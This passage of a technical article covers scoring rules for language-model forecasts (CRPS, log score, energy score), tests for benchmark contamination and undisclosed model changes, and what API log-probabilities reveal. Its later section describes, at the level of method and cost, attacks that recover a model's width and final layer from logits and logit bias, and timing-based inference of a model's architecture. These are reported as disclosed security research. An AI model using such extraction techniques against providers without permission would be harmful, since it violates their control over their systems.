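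(1/n) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2n²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

It compares each sample with itself as well as with the others. Those comparisons are always zero, so the estimator understates the forecast's spread and makes the score too high, on average by E|X − X′| / (2n). Replacing n² with n(n − 1) removes the bias:

(1/n) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2n(n − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

Suppose the samples are 2, 4 and 9 and the outcome is 5. The average distance to the outcome is 2.67. The double sum is 28, so the plug-in estimate is 2.67 − 28/18 = 1.11 and the unbiased estimate is 2.67 − 28/12 = 0.33.

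The bias shrinks quickly with more samples. A forecaster who reports the true distribution has an expected CRPS of ½ E|X − X′|, and the plug-in estimator inflates that score by a fraction 1/n, or 10% with 10 samples and 5% with 20. The inflation is larger for wide forecasts than for narrow ones, so it slightly favours overconfident models. Two models whose scores are within a couple of per cent of each other could swap ranks. Gruver and colleagues define CRPS from the samples' cumulative distribution, which amounts to the plug-in estimator.

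Access to digit probabilities would make likelihood scoring possible and would also improve CRPS. Yan and colleagues show how to calculate F(z), the probability of a value up to z, exactly and without drawing samples. For a two-digit number, F(42) is the probability that the first digit is below 4, plus the probability that the first digit is 4 and the second is at most 2. If the model assigns 0.5 to first digits below 4, 0.3 to a first digit of 4, and 0.4 to a second digit of at most 2 after a 4, then F(42) is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.62. The calculation needs the model's probabilities at only two positions, however many values lie below the threshold. Later values in a series would still require some sampling, because their probabilities depend on the values before them.

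### What makes a score proper

Both scores reward honesty, in a precise sense that statisticians usually take from a 2007 paper by Gneiting and Raftery, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Suppose outcomes follow a distribution G and a forecaster reports F. A score S, where lower is better, is proper if no report has a lower expected score than the truth:

E[S(y, G)] ≤ E[S(y, F)], with y drawn from G

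A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true distribution minimizes its expected score. For forecasts of a single number, CRPS and the log score (the NLL of the outcome) are both strictly proper, but they penalize wrong forecasts differently. If the true distribution is G, forecasting F instead raises the expected CRPS by the squared difference between the two cumulative curves, added up over all values. It raises the expected log score by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the ratio of the two probabilities at each value.

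For a series of numbers, researchers usually calculate CRPS at each step and take the average. That average is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecast with the correct distribution at each step gets the best expected score even if it is wrong about how the steps depend on each other. The log score of the whole series remains strictly proper.

### Three cases where the scores differ

The following examples use invented forecasts. Log loss is the NLL of what happened.

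| What happens | Forecast A | Forecast B | CRPS: A, B | Log loss: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, each 0 or 1, come out equal, as they always do | 0.5 on both being 0, 0.5 on both being 1 | Each step 0 or 1 with probability 0.5, independently | 0.25, 0.25 per step | 0.69, 1.39 |
| A rare event occurs | Probability 0.001 | Probability 0.000001 | 0.998, 1.000 | 6.9, 13.8 |
| The value is 1000 | 0.1 on 1000, 0.9 on 999 | 0.1 on 1000, 0.9 on 1 | 0.81, 809 | 2.3, 2.3 |

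In the first case, forecast B misses the link between the steps, and CRPS doesn't measure this error. If 1 means a week of high demand, A gives a 50% chance of two such weeks in a row, while B gives 25%. A shop that planned its stock using B would run out twice as often as it expected. Over ten linked weeks, B would give a chance of less than one in a thousand that demand stays high throughout, when the true chance is still 50%. A language model writes each value after reading the earlier ones, so it could get such links right, but doing so would not improve its per-step CRPS.

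In the second case, the two forecasts have nearly equal CRPS scores because CRPS can't exceed 1 for an event that either happens or doesn't. Log loss has no upper limit, and it doubles from one forecast to the other. With only 20 samples from each forecast, the event would almost certainly appear in neither set, and an evaluator would compute a CRPS of exactly 1 for both.

The third case favours CRPS. Forecast A puts most of its probability one unit away from the outcome, and B puts it 999 units away. Log loss depends only on the probability given to the outcome, which is the same in both forecasts, so it scores them equally. Yan and colleagues give this as a reason to train with CRPS, since a number close to the truth may share none of its digits, as with 999 and 1000.

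The two scores can also rank forecasts in opposite orders. If B's probability for 1000 rises from 0.1 to 0.2, with the remaining 0.8 still on 1, its log loss falls to 1.6, better than A's 2.3. Its CRPS is still about 639, compared with A's 0.81. Someone ordering supplies would much prefer A, but B is the better forecast for someone who will be paid only if they name the exact value.

CRPS measures distance, so it depends on the units of the data. Measuring a series in grams instead of kilograms multiplies every score by 1,000, so a plain average over several series mostly reflects those with the largest numbers. Evaluators therefore have to normalise, and how they do so can change the ranking. A change of units adds the same constant to every model's NLL, so the differences between models stay the same.

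### The energy score

An evaluator can test the links between steps without likelihoods by scoring whole sampled series. The energy score has the same form as CRPS, but X, X′ and y are now complete series, and the distance between two of them is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

In the example with two linked steps, suppose both come out as 1. Half of forecast A's samples are exactly right and half are wrong at both steps, a distance of √2 from the outcome, so its energy score is 0.707 − 0.354 = 0.354. A quarter of forecast B's samples are exactly right, half are wrong at one step, and a quarter are wrong at both, so its score is 0.854 − 0.427 = 0.427. A's lower energy score is better, but the margin is narrower than under log loss, which is twice as high for B.

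An outsider can calculate the energy score from the samples collected for CRPS, as long as each sample is a complete series. Gruver and colleagues could have done this for GPT-4. Researchers in other areas of forecasting already report both scores. For example, in *Assessing the Performance–Efficiency Trade-off of Foundation Models in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, Lettner, El Ashhab and colleagues (2026) used both to compare models, none of them language models, that forecast hourly prices for the next day. They trained one of the models to minimise the energy score.

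A simpler alternative is to calculate CRPS for a total, such as demand over both weeks. In the same example, forecast A scores 0.5 and forecast B scores 0.625. But this method detects only errors that affect the total, and in some published tests it failed to separate naive forecasts from the best available ones.

### How often each score detects a bad forecast

A proper score favours the true distribution on average, but an evaluator has only a limited number of outcomes and samples. In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) measured how often different scores detect a flawed forecast in practice. They built pairs of distributions, one true and one with a known error, and drew outcomes from the true one. They checked whether each score was significantly worse for the flawed forecast, using a test with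 a 5% false alarm rate.

The size of each error was set so that negative log-likelihood (NLL) would detect it 80% of the time with 30 outcomes. The table shows detection rates for some of the 19 kinds of error, using the best number of samples and averaging over problems with different numbers of variables. Where the table gives a range, it covers two ways of calculating the same score.

| Error in the forecast | NLL | CRPS | Energy score |
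|---|---|---|---|
| Average too high for every variable | 80% | 77–84% | 76–83% |
| Spread too small for one variable | 80% | 40% | 10–11% |
| Lopsided shape missed for every variable | 80% | 26–33% | 9% |
| Correlations between all variables missing | 80% | 8–9% | 21–25% |
| Correlations within separate pairs missing | 80% | 8% | 11% |
| One of the distribution's peaks missing | 80% | 9% | 9–10% |

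CRPS detected a wrong average about as well as NLL, but it detected missing correlations little more often than the false-alarm rate. The energy score did better on missing correlations but was still far behind NLL. Marcotte and colleagues estimate that it would need hundreds or thousands of outcomes, instead of 30, to match NLL there. The Dawid–Sebastiani score, which an evaluator can calculate from the samples' averages and covariances, detected missing correlations 38% to 52% of the time. But it assumes a bell-shaped distribution, which matched these test cases, and it failed when the distribution had several peaks.

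NLL's advantage has a theoretical basis, because comparing likelihoods is the most powerful test for choosing between two fully specified distributions. But an evaluator comparing two language models usually has two imperfect forecasts, and the theory doesn't guarantee that the one with the higher likelihood is more useful. The benchmark also includes only errors that NLL can detect, so it was unlikely to include cases where CRPS does much better.

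Marcotte and colleagues also tried a more realistic problem. The manager of a network of solar plants has to choose which plants to shut down for maintenance and promise how much electricity the others will deliver, with a heavy penalty for any shortfall. If the forecasts ignore correlations, the manager may keep only the plants in one area running and lose most of the output to a single bank of cloud. The researchers fitted a model to real solar data, treated it as the truth, and introduced three errors into its forecasts:

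| Error | Lost profit | NLL | CRPS | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations removed | 2.3% | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| Every value 5% too high | 3.0% | 100% | 85% | 75% |
| 0.05 added to every value | 5.1% | 100% | 100% | 19% |

CRPS missed the first error completely, and the energy score usually missed the third, which was the most serious. An evaluator who has no access to likelihoods is therefore safer reporting both scores than replacing one with the other.

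The number of samples also matters. With fewer samples than variables, CRPS and the energy score detected a wrong average less than 20% of the time in the synthetic tests, and Marcotte and colleagues estimate that matching NLL would have taken 300 outcomes. They recommend using many more samples and outcomes than is usual. Each time step counts as a variable, and two of the Darts series had 705 and 900 observations, so their test portions were roughly 140 and 180 steps long. Twenty samples is few for series of that length, and each series supplied only one test period. The Darts results are therefore better evidence for a large difference, such as the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4, than for a small one.

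### Recent tests of closed models

Evaluators still use CRPS for closed models, but they don't always compute it from samples. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) had 24 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, state percentiles of their forecasts. The models read reports on the state of three simulated worlds (a city-building game, a strategy game and a disease outbreak) and predicted outcomes such as a city's population several years later. The researchers then ran each simulation forward 1,000 times from the same point, so they could compare each forecast with a distribution of outcomes instead of a single result.

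The models gave five percentiles for each number, such as the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th. Lee and colleagues scored each percentile with the pinball loss. For the 90th percentile, the loss is 0.9 times the distance to the outcome if the outcome is above it, and 0.1 times the distance if the outcome is below it. If a model's 90th percentile is 50, the loss is 9 for an outcome of 60 and 1 for an outcome of 40. Averaging the pinball loss over every possible percentile and doubling it gives CRPS exactly, so using five percentiles gives an approximation. Lee and colleagues then subtracted the score of the true percentiles, leaving only the loss due to forecasting errors.

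Asking the model for five percentiles takes one request, whereas sampling its forecasts would take 20 or more. However, the score can't distinguish between two forecasts that share the same five percentiles. It also scores each quantity separately, so like any per-step CRPS, it doesn't measure links between steps. The written percentiles may differ from the distribution an evaluator would get by sampling the model's forecasts.

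The test still found clear weaknesses. In the strategy game, the range between a model's 5th and 95th percentiles should have contained 90% of outcomes but contained between 22% and 77%, depending on the model. In the same game, a simple baseline that added the changes seen in other games to the current value beat all 24 models, scoring 0.070 against 0.402 for the best model. In the city game, 11 of the 24 beat a similar baseline. Some of the loss was unavoidable because the models read a summary, while the simulation continued from the complete state of the world.

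Models also set their upper percentiles too low for distant dates. In the strategy game, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 56% of the time on average, when the rate should have been at most 25%. The same error appeared with real data on historical measles cases in US states, where outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded the 75th percentile 82% of the time, averaged over 28 models.

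For rare events, Lee and colleagues switched to a log score, because squared error barely distinguishes between small probabilities. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1.5%, and one model assigns it 5% while another assigns it 0.1%. The expected squared-error penalty is 0.0012 for the first and 0.0002 for the second, so the second looks about six times better. The log score reverses the order, with penalties of 0.025 and 0.039 bits, because 0.1% is a fifteenth of the true probability, while 5% is a little over three times it. An evaluator who needs to know whether a model gives rare disasters too little probability would want the log score's ranking.

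Closed models could be given a log score because each model had written down its probability. However, Lee and colleagues had to treat any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1% so that a single answer of zero wouldn't produce an infinite penalty. Their test therefore can't distinguish a forecast of one in a thousand from one in a million. In practice, the models' forecasts were too high. In the city game, the rare events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%.

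TimesX, a benchmark from July 2026, estimates CRPS from repeated runs. For *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 190 real series, including commodity prices and the popularity of search terms, along with written background such as holidays and news. Their main measure is the error of a single forecast, because most of the methods they tested produce only one number per step. For CRPS, they ran each method ten times per forecast, treated the runs as samples, and used the unbiased estimator. The first three models in the table are language models, which received the background text as well as the numbers, and the others are specialised forecasting models, which received only the numbers. Lower is better in both columns.

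| Model | Error of a single forecast | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.643 | 0.258 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.650 | 0.276 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.708 | 0.277 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.645 | 0.293 |
| Sundial | 0.771 | 0.278 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 0.722 | 0.327 |

TimesFM-2.5 almost matched GPT-4o on single forecasts but ranked fifth of six on CRPS, while Sundial rose from last to fourth. Liu and colleagues suggest that the background text helped the language models spread probability over several plausible futures.

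That explanation depends on whether ten runs represent a model's uncertainty. A model that gives its best guess every time will produce ten similar numbers, and its CRPS will be close to its absolute error, even if it could have described a wide range of outcomes when asked. This matters particularly for TimesFM, which reports its uncertainty as quantiles, according to *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). That paper builds 25 complete series from the quantiles for each forecast before scoring them. Some of the difference between language models and specialised ones in TimesX could therefore come from how each type of model produced its ten runs.

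## Detecting leaked test questions and changed models

A correctly calculated benchmark score can still mislead if the test questions were in the model's training data or if the provider has changed the model since the test. Outsiders can detect many changed models from output text alone, but this costs more and is less sensitive than using log-probabilities. Leaked questions are harder to detect. Output text can sometimes show that a model has memorised a test but can't rule out a leak, and the best-founded check needs prompt scoring.

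### The ordering test

Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which can include copies of benchmarks that slip through their filters. Researchers call this contamination. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) test for it using the order of the questions. In many benchmarks that order is arbitrary, so a model should not systematically give the published order a higher likelihood than a shuffled one unless it was trained on the file and learned which question follows which.

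In the simplest version, the evaluator scores the benchmark in its published order and in m random orders, then calculates

p = (number of shuffled orders with a higher likelihood + 1) / (m + 1)

If 2 of 99 shuffled orders rank above the published one, the published order is third of 100 and p is 0.03. For a model that never saw the benchmark, the published order is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. An evaluator who reports contamination only when p is at most 0.05 will therefore wrongly flag such a model at most 5% of the time, whatever its size or training.

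With 99 shuffles, p can't fall below 0.01, and getting a much smaller p-value would take an impractical number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the benchmark into about 50 blocks of neighbouring questions. For each block, they subtract the average log-likelihood of the shuffled orders from the log-likelihood of the published order, and they use a t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks is above zero. This version can give extremely small p-values, but its false-alarm guarantee is only approximate and assumes that the questions are independent.

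To test the method, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten planted test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. The method missed all three sets that appeared once in the training data, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. For the seven sets that appeared 10 to 100 times, the block version gave p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower. In another experiment, the method began to detect test sets at around four copies. The misses may not matter much, since earlier research suggests that a single copy barely raises a model's score.

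The researchers also ran the test on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two older open models, using eight benchmarks. The strongest sign of leaked questions was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral on a set of school science questions, which is borderline evidence after so many tests.

The guarantee fails if the published order carries information, for example because the file is sorted or groups related questions. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a multilingual benchmarking study, used the test on several open models with about 7 billion parameters and reported contamination in all but one. One of the flagged datasets, XQuAD, contains several questions about each passage, so its order may not be arbitrary. Oren and colleagues ask benchmark authors to shuffle their questions before publication and to say they did so.

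A high p-value doesn't rule out leaked questions either. The test checks whether the model was trained on a file of the questions in their published order, so it can miss questions that were reworded, reshuffled or copied one at a time.

### Min-K% Prob

Min-K% Prob checks whether a single text, rather than a whole benchmark, was in a model's training data. In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) reasoned that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns a low probability, while a text from its training data contains fewer. Their score is the average log-probability of the k% least likely tokens, with k set to 20.

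In a ten-token text, that means the two least likely tokens. If their log-probabilities are −6 and −4, the score is −5. If they are −2.5 and −2.1, the score is −2.3, and this higher score means the text is more likely to have been in the training data. The evaluator has to choose the cut-off using texts known to be in or out of the training data, and the method does not guarantee any particular false-alarm rate.

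Min-K% Prob separated Wikipedia articles about events before 2017 from articles about events after the start of 2023, which the models could not have seen. Its average AUROC was 0.72, though differences in subject and style between the old and new articles may have helped. In a cleaner experiment, Shi and colleagues trained a model on some questions from four benchmarks and held back others from the same benchmarks. Min-K% Prob reached an AUROC of 0.86, slightly above the 0.84 for ordinary perplexity. When the researchers made each training update ten times smaller, its AUROC fell to 0.64.

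They also tested a GPT-3 model, which still had prompt scoring, on excerpts from 100 copyrighted books. For nearly 90 of the books, the method classified more than half the excerpts as training data. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and its contemporary Jurassic-1 that returns probabilities for tokens the user chooses.

Both methods depend on such probabilities because the evaluator supplies the text. A list of the top 20 tokens doesn't help when the words of interest are unlikely. Sampling is impractical for the ordering test. A benchmark of 1,000 questions with 50 tokens each has 50,000 tokens, so estimating its likelihood in 51 orders would take over 2.5 million requests, even with one sample per token and an API that allowed prefilling. With prompt scoring, processing the same text would cost about $13 at Claude Opus 5's input price.

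### Looking for leaked questions in a model's outputs

An outsider can instead give the model part of a test question and ask for the rest. In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) give the model the dataset's name, the beginning of an item and the item's label, and ask it to complete the item exactly. They try ten items and flag the dataset if GPT-4, acting as judge, finds one exact match or two near-exact ones.

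One item in a language-understanding benchmark begins with a dog chasing a cat up a tree, where it waits at the top. When the prompt named the dataset, GPT-4 completed the item with the dataset's exact wording, "The cat waited at the top." Without the name, it wrote a longer sentence of its own.

Across seven datasets, this method agreed with human judges 92% to 100% of the time, and it flagged the test sets of AG News, WNLI and XSum as leaked to GPT-4. But the human judges only compared the completions with the originals and did not know what GPT-4 had been trained on. Their agreement therefore shows that the automatic judge recognises copied text, but gives little evidence of how many leaks the method misses. Golchin and Surdeanu checked for misses by training GPT-3.5 on three datasets, and the method detected all three.

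A model can benefit from leaked questions without being able to repeat them. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) tested a related method that samples several answers to a question and treats near-identical answers as a sign of contamination. The method worked when the researchers trained small models on leaked mathematics problems by adjusting all the models' weights, which made the answers nearly identical. But it sometimes performed no better than chance when training adjusted only a small set of added weights, even though the models had learned from the problems.

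Contamination is also harder to detect in reasoning models. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) contaminated models with half the questions in each benchmark, tried ten detection methods, and found that reinforcement learning conceals the contamination. The leading closed models have all had extensive reinforcement learning, so a test that finds no contamination in one of them is weak evidence that there is none.

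Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) report the best text-only results so far in *Uncovering the Tells*. They ask the model to predict the next token of a document, first from the document alone and then with excerpts from similar documents in the same dataset placed before it. The excerpts usually help with unfamiliar text, but they can disrupt the model's recall of a memorised passage. In one document that a small open model had seen in training, the excerpts corrected 2 wrong predictions and made 11 correct ones wrong. In an unseen document, they corrected 10 and made 1 wrong.

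The table shows how well several methods separated seen from unseen datasets on 11 open models whose training data is known:

| Method | Needs prompt scoring? | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues' method | No | 0.95 |
| Continuing a passage word for word | No | 0.73 |
| SimMIA, another text-only method | No | 0.67 |
| SA-MIA, another text-only method | No | 0.56 |
| Min-K% Prob | Yes | 0.60 |
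| CoDeC, which measures the same effect with log-probabilities | Yes | 0.96 |

Lau and colleagues detected 89% of seen datasets while wrongly flagging 5% of unseen ones. This is much better than the earlier text-only methods, but all the unseen datasets were newer than the models, so differences in subject or style may explain part of this result. The signal mostly remained after training on example responses and human preferences, though the paper's main tests of trained models did not cover reinforcement learning for reasoning.

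Lau and colleagues also tried the method on closed commercial models, using up to 3,200 requests per test, and describe those results as mainly exploratory. The method compares the model's most likely tokens, which a single sample may not return when an API fixes the temperature at 1. An evaluator would have to sample each position several times or accept a noisier score.

Benchmark creators can prepare new test sets so that evaluators can check for leaks using only a model's text answers. *DyePack* (2025) adds extra items with deliberately chosen answers to a test set before release, then checks whether a model has learned them. If eight planted patterns each point to one of four letters, chosen at random, a model that never saw the file would have about a 1 in 65,000 chance of matching all eight. Evaluators can therefore calculate the false-alarm rate, but the method can't help with benchmarks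 that are already public.

### Model Equality Testing

Providers sometimes change a model without saying so, and the change may be accidental. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's replies for weeks, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. Hosts of open-weight models can also change them by quantising them, or storing the weights less precisely, to save money.

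*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) detects changes to a model served through an API by comparing two collections of generated text. For an open-weight model, one collection comes from the published weights and the other from the API. For a closed model, an outsider can only compare the API's current outputs with its earlier ones, which can reveal a change but not whether the first version was the advertised one.

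The test counts the positions where two replies to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose replies from the first collection match each other at 20 positions on average, replies from the second match each other at 22, and replies from different collections match at 15. The test statistic is 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12. The statistic would be close to zero if both collections came from the same model. To check whether 12 is unusually large, the evaluator repeatedly shuffles the replies between the two collections and recalculates the statistic.

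The test detected a typical quantised or watermarked model 77.4% of the time, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, using 25 prompts, ten replies per prompt and up to 50 tokens per reply. It nearly always detected a switch to a different model family. Subtler changes can be harder to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) detected 8-bit versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. They also trained text classifiers to tell quantised models from the originals, but the classifiers did no better than guessing.

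In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints serving four Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. A difference doesn't prove that a provider swapped the model, because an incorrectly implemented sampling setting would also change the text.

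### Tracking log-probabilities over time

Log-probabilities make the same check far cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. It repeats this about ten times, averages each token's log-probability, and compares the averages with those from an earlier date.

A later paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), gets much of this sensitivity from text. Its method searches for very short prompts for which the two most likely first output tokens are almost tied, then checks whether both keep appearing at a temperature of 0. A tiny change in the model usually breaks the tie.

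Suppose two tokens are tied and a change to the model raises one token's logit by 0.01. At a temperature of 0.001, that token's probability jumps from 50% to more than 99.99%, so a few samples can reveal the change. At a temperature of 1, it rises only to 50.25%, and detecting the difference reliably would take more than 100,000 samples.

Both papers tested their methods on open models that they had altered slightly. The costs are for one check every hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices:

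| Method | Uses log-probabilities? | Models altered | Yearly cost | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Yes | 5 | $0.14 | 0.915 |
| Model Equality Testing, temperature 1 | No | 5 | $146 | 0.670 |
| Repeating 100 algebra questions | No | 5 | $332 | 0.878 |
| Near-tied tokens, temperature 0 | No | 9 | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| Model Equality Testing, temperature 0 | No | 9 | $67 | 0.88 |

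Log-probability tracking was about 1,000 times cheaper than Model Equality Testing in its original form, and also more sensitive. It could reliably detect the removal of about one weight in a thousand, whereas Model Equality Testing needed about half the weights to be removed. Log-probability tracking could also detect a single step of further training. The near-tie method did almost as well at detecting that single step, with an AUROC of 0.87.

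Both methods have found apparent model changes on commercial endpoints. Log-probability tracking flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints over more than four months. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models and none were on OpenAI's own API. The near-tie method found eight across 53 endpoints in 23 days. One of those eight matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which had replaced a Mistral model with a different one.

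The cheapest method needs log-probabilities, and it is the least available because only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter in 2025 returned them. The near-tie method found usable prompts on 78% of the 131 endpoints Chauvin and colleagues tried, but it needs a temperature near 0 and a visible first token, so it can't be used on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. It is also unreliable on Gemini 3.6 Flash, which ignores the temperature setting. Many prompts would produce varied replies there and be mistaken for near-ties.

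### Run-to-run variation

An unchanged model can return slightly different log-probabilities for the same request. Servers process several users' requests in one batch, and rounding errors vary with the batch size. Successive requests may also go to different hardware. An evaluator needs to know how much the values normally vary before concluding that the model has changed. On live endpoints, log-probability tracking reported a change only when its statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above a fixed minimum.

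This removes many false alarms but doesn't identify the cause of a real change. New hardware or software can shift the log-probabilities persistently even if the weights stay the same. Such a shift may matter as much as a new model to someone trying to repeat an experiment, but it leaves serious doubt about whether the provider substituted a different model.

At a temperature of 1, random sampling usually hides these small numerical differences, but differences in sampling settings become a bigger problem. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, notes that honest hosts use different temperatures, repetition penalties and default instructions. When the paper set the alarm threshold high enough to tolerate these differences, an adapted version of Model Equality Testing never detected a host that sent 10% of its requests to another model.

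*API-TAIL* describes a better test that scores each reply under the advertised model, adjusts for an overall shift in temperature, and counts the replies that remain unusual. With 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The endpoint only has to return text, but the auditor needs the advertised model's weights. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts tests that compare distributions with checks that fix the random seed, which avoids much of the sampling noise. The fixed-seed checks also need a trusted copy of the model, so neither approach helps an outsider check Claude or GPT-6.

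### What a text-only check costs on a closed model

Model Equality Testing can still be used on a closed model with a fixed temperature of 1, because it was designed for that temperature. A check of Claude Opus 5 with 250 replies of 50 tokens each would cost about $0.40 with reasoning off, or about $140 a year if run daily. With 1,000 reasoning tokens per reply, it would cost about $6.60 per check, or about $2,400 a year. Hidden reasoning may also make the replies more varied, in which case the evaluator would need more of them to detect the same change.

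At that price, an evaluator can expect to notice a switch to a very different model, but could easily miss light retraining or a substitute model that handles a small share of requests. Running the check just before and just after a benchmark is cheaper than running it daily, and would catch large changes in between.

Evaluators can't recover the ordering test for leaked questions by spending more. If a closed model completes a long, distinctive item exactly, that is still good evidence that the item was in its training data, but a failed completion is only weak evidence that it wasn't. An evaluator who needs to rule out a leak is better off writing new questions and keeping them private, although the provider can see any questions sent through the API.

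## What withholding probabilities protects, and what access evaluators could be given

Withholding log-probabilities protects part of a model's weights and makes its size harder to estimate. It also makes copying the model's abilities more expensive, though competitors can still train on the text it generates. Most evaluations need far fewer log-probabilities than attempts to extract a model's details or copy its abilities, so developers could give identified evaluators much of the access they have lost at little risk. OpenAI and Google have not said why their recent models return fewer log-probabilities or none.

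### What log-probabilities reveal about a model

In its last step, a language model turns an internal list of numbers into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The length of that list, called the model's width, is much smaller than the vocabulary. In a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, for example, 4,096 numbers determine all 100,000 logits. The logits therefore cannot all vary independently, and anyone who collects enough complete sets of them can work out the width and most of the information about the final layer of weights.

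Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this to commercial models with OpenAI's permission. They recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12, up to a mathematical transformation that outputs can't reveal. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the widths but asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers estimated that extracting GPT-3.5 Turbo's final layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000, but they did not do it.

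*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096. The measurements gave a width between 4,600 and 4,650, but faulty outputs would raise that figure, and developers usually choose powers of two. Most known models with a width of 4,096 have about 7 billion parameters, but GPT-3.5 Turbo could have many more if it uses only some of its weights for each token.

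Recovering the final layer does not produce a working copy of the model. In a 7-billion-parameter model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, that layer would hold about 410 million weights, or 6% of the total. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer and no immediate practical use for the recovered one, though it might help with other attacks.

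Log-probabilities can reveal other details too. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used the log-probabilities from a single request to infer how precisely a provider stores a model's logits. They found that GPT-4 used 32-bit numbers, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. *What do your logits know?* (2026) used the top 20 logits to predict, more accurately than chance, details of a model's input that the question had not asked about.

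Auditors can use some of the same information. Finlayson and colleagues treat the pattern in a model's logits as a signature. If the logits change but the signature stays the same, the provider may have edited a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the signature changes as well, the provider has probably retrained the whole model or replaced it. They conclude that these benefits outweigh the harm to providers, and that providers do not need to change their APIs.

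According to a post by Carlini's team, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers told Google and OpenAI about the attack in December 2023. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted the use of log-probabilities together with logit bias, the setting that raises or lowers a chosen token's logit. The combination had made the attack about ten times cheaper. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

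OpenAI kept log-probabilities after this change. In a forum thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user reported getting the top 20 log-probabilities instead of the top 5. Removing log-probabilities alone would not have stopped the attack, because a slower version needs only logit bias and the generated text. Removing logit bias would have stopped it, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way around that.

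The 2024 attacks therefore explain the restriction on logit bias, but not why GPT-5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash return no log-probabilities. They also can't explain why OpenAI's chat interface had no prompt scoring when it launched in early 2023, months before the researchers notified the company.

### What restrictive APIs still reveal

An API that returns only one log-probability for each generated token still leaks some information about a model's size. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the widths of 32 open-weight models under this restriction, without logit bias. The average error was 23%. The estimates were exact for four models and within 10% for 12.

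They also used response times to estimate the number of layers and parameters. For models with more than 3 billion parameters, these estimates were off by about 53% on average, even when the method had an accurate width. When it used its own estimate of the width, the average error in the parameter count was about 65%, so a model with 30 billion parameters could appear to have anywhere from about 10 billion to 50 billion.

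The method is also expensive. It typically needs about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost about $2 million at Claude Opus 5's input price. Ellis and colleagues put the cost at 12 to 190 times that of the 2024 attack. They didn't test any model with more than 30 billion parameters. The method can't be used on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 because they return no log-probabilities.

Outsiders can still learn about a model's design when its provider hides every log-probability. In *Leaky Language Models*, Majidi, Mireshghallah and Taram (2026) used the time between tokens to infer details of commercial models and of how providers run them. Ellis and colleagues also describe a method by Li that needs only a model's text output. It estimates the model's size from how many questions about obscure facts the model answers correctly, because larger models can memorise more.

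A competitor can therefore roughly estimate a model's size without log-probabilities, using response times or quiz questions. Neither method can reveal the final layer's weights, so removing log-probabilities protects those weights better than it protects the model's size.

### How much probabilities help a copier

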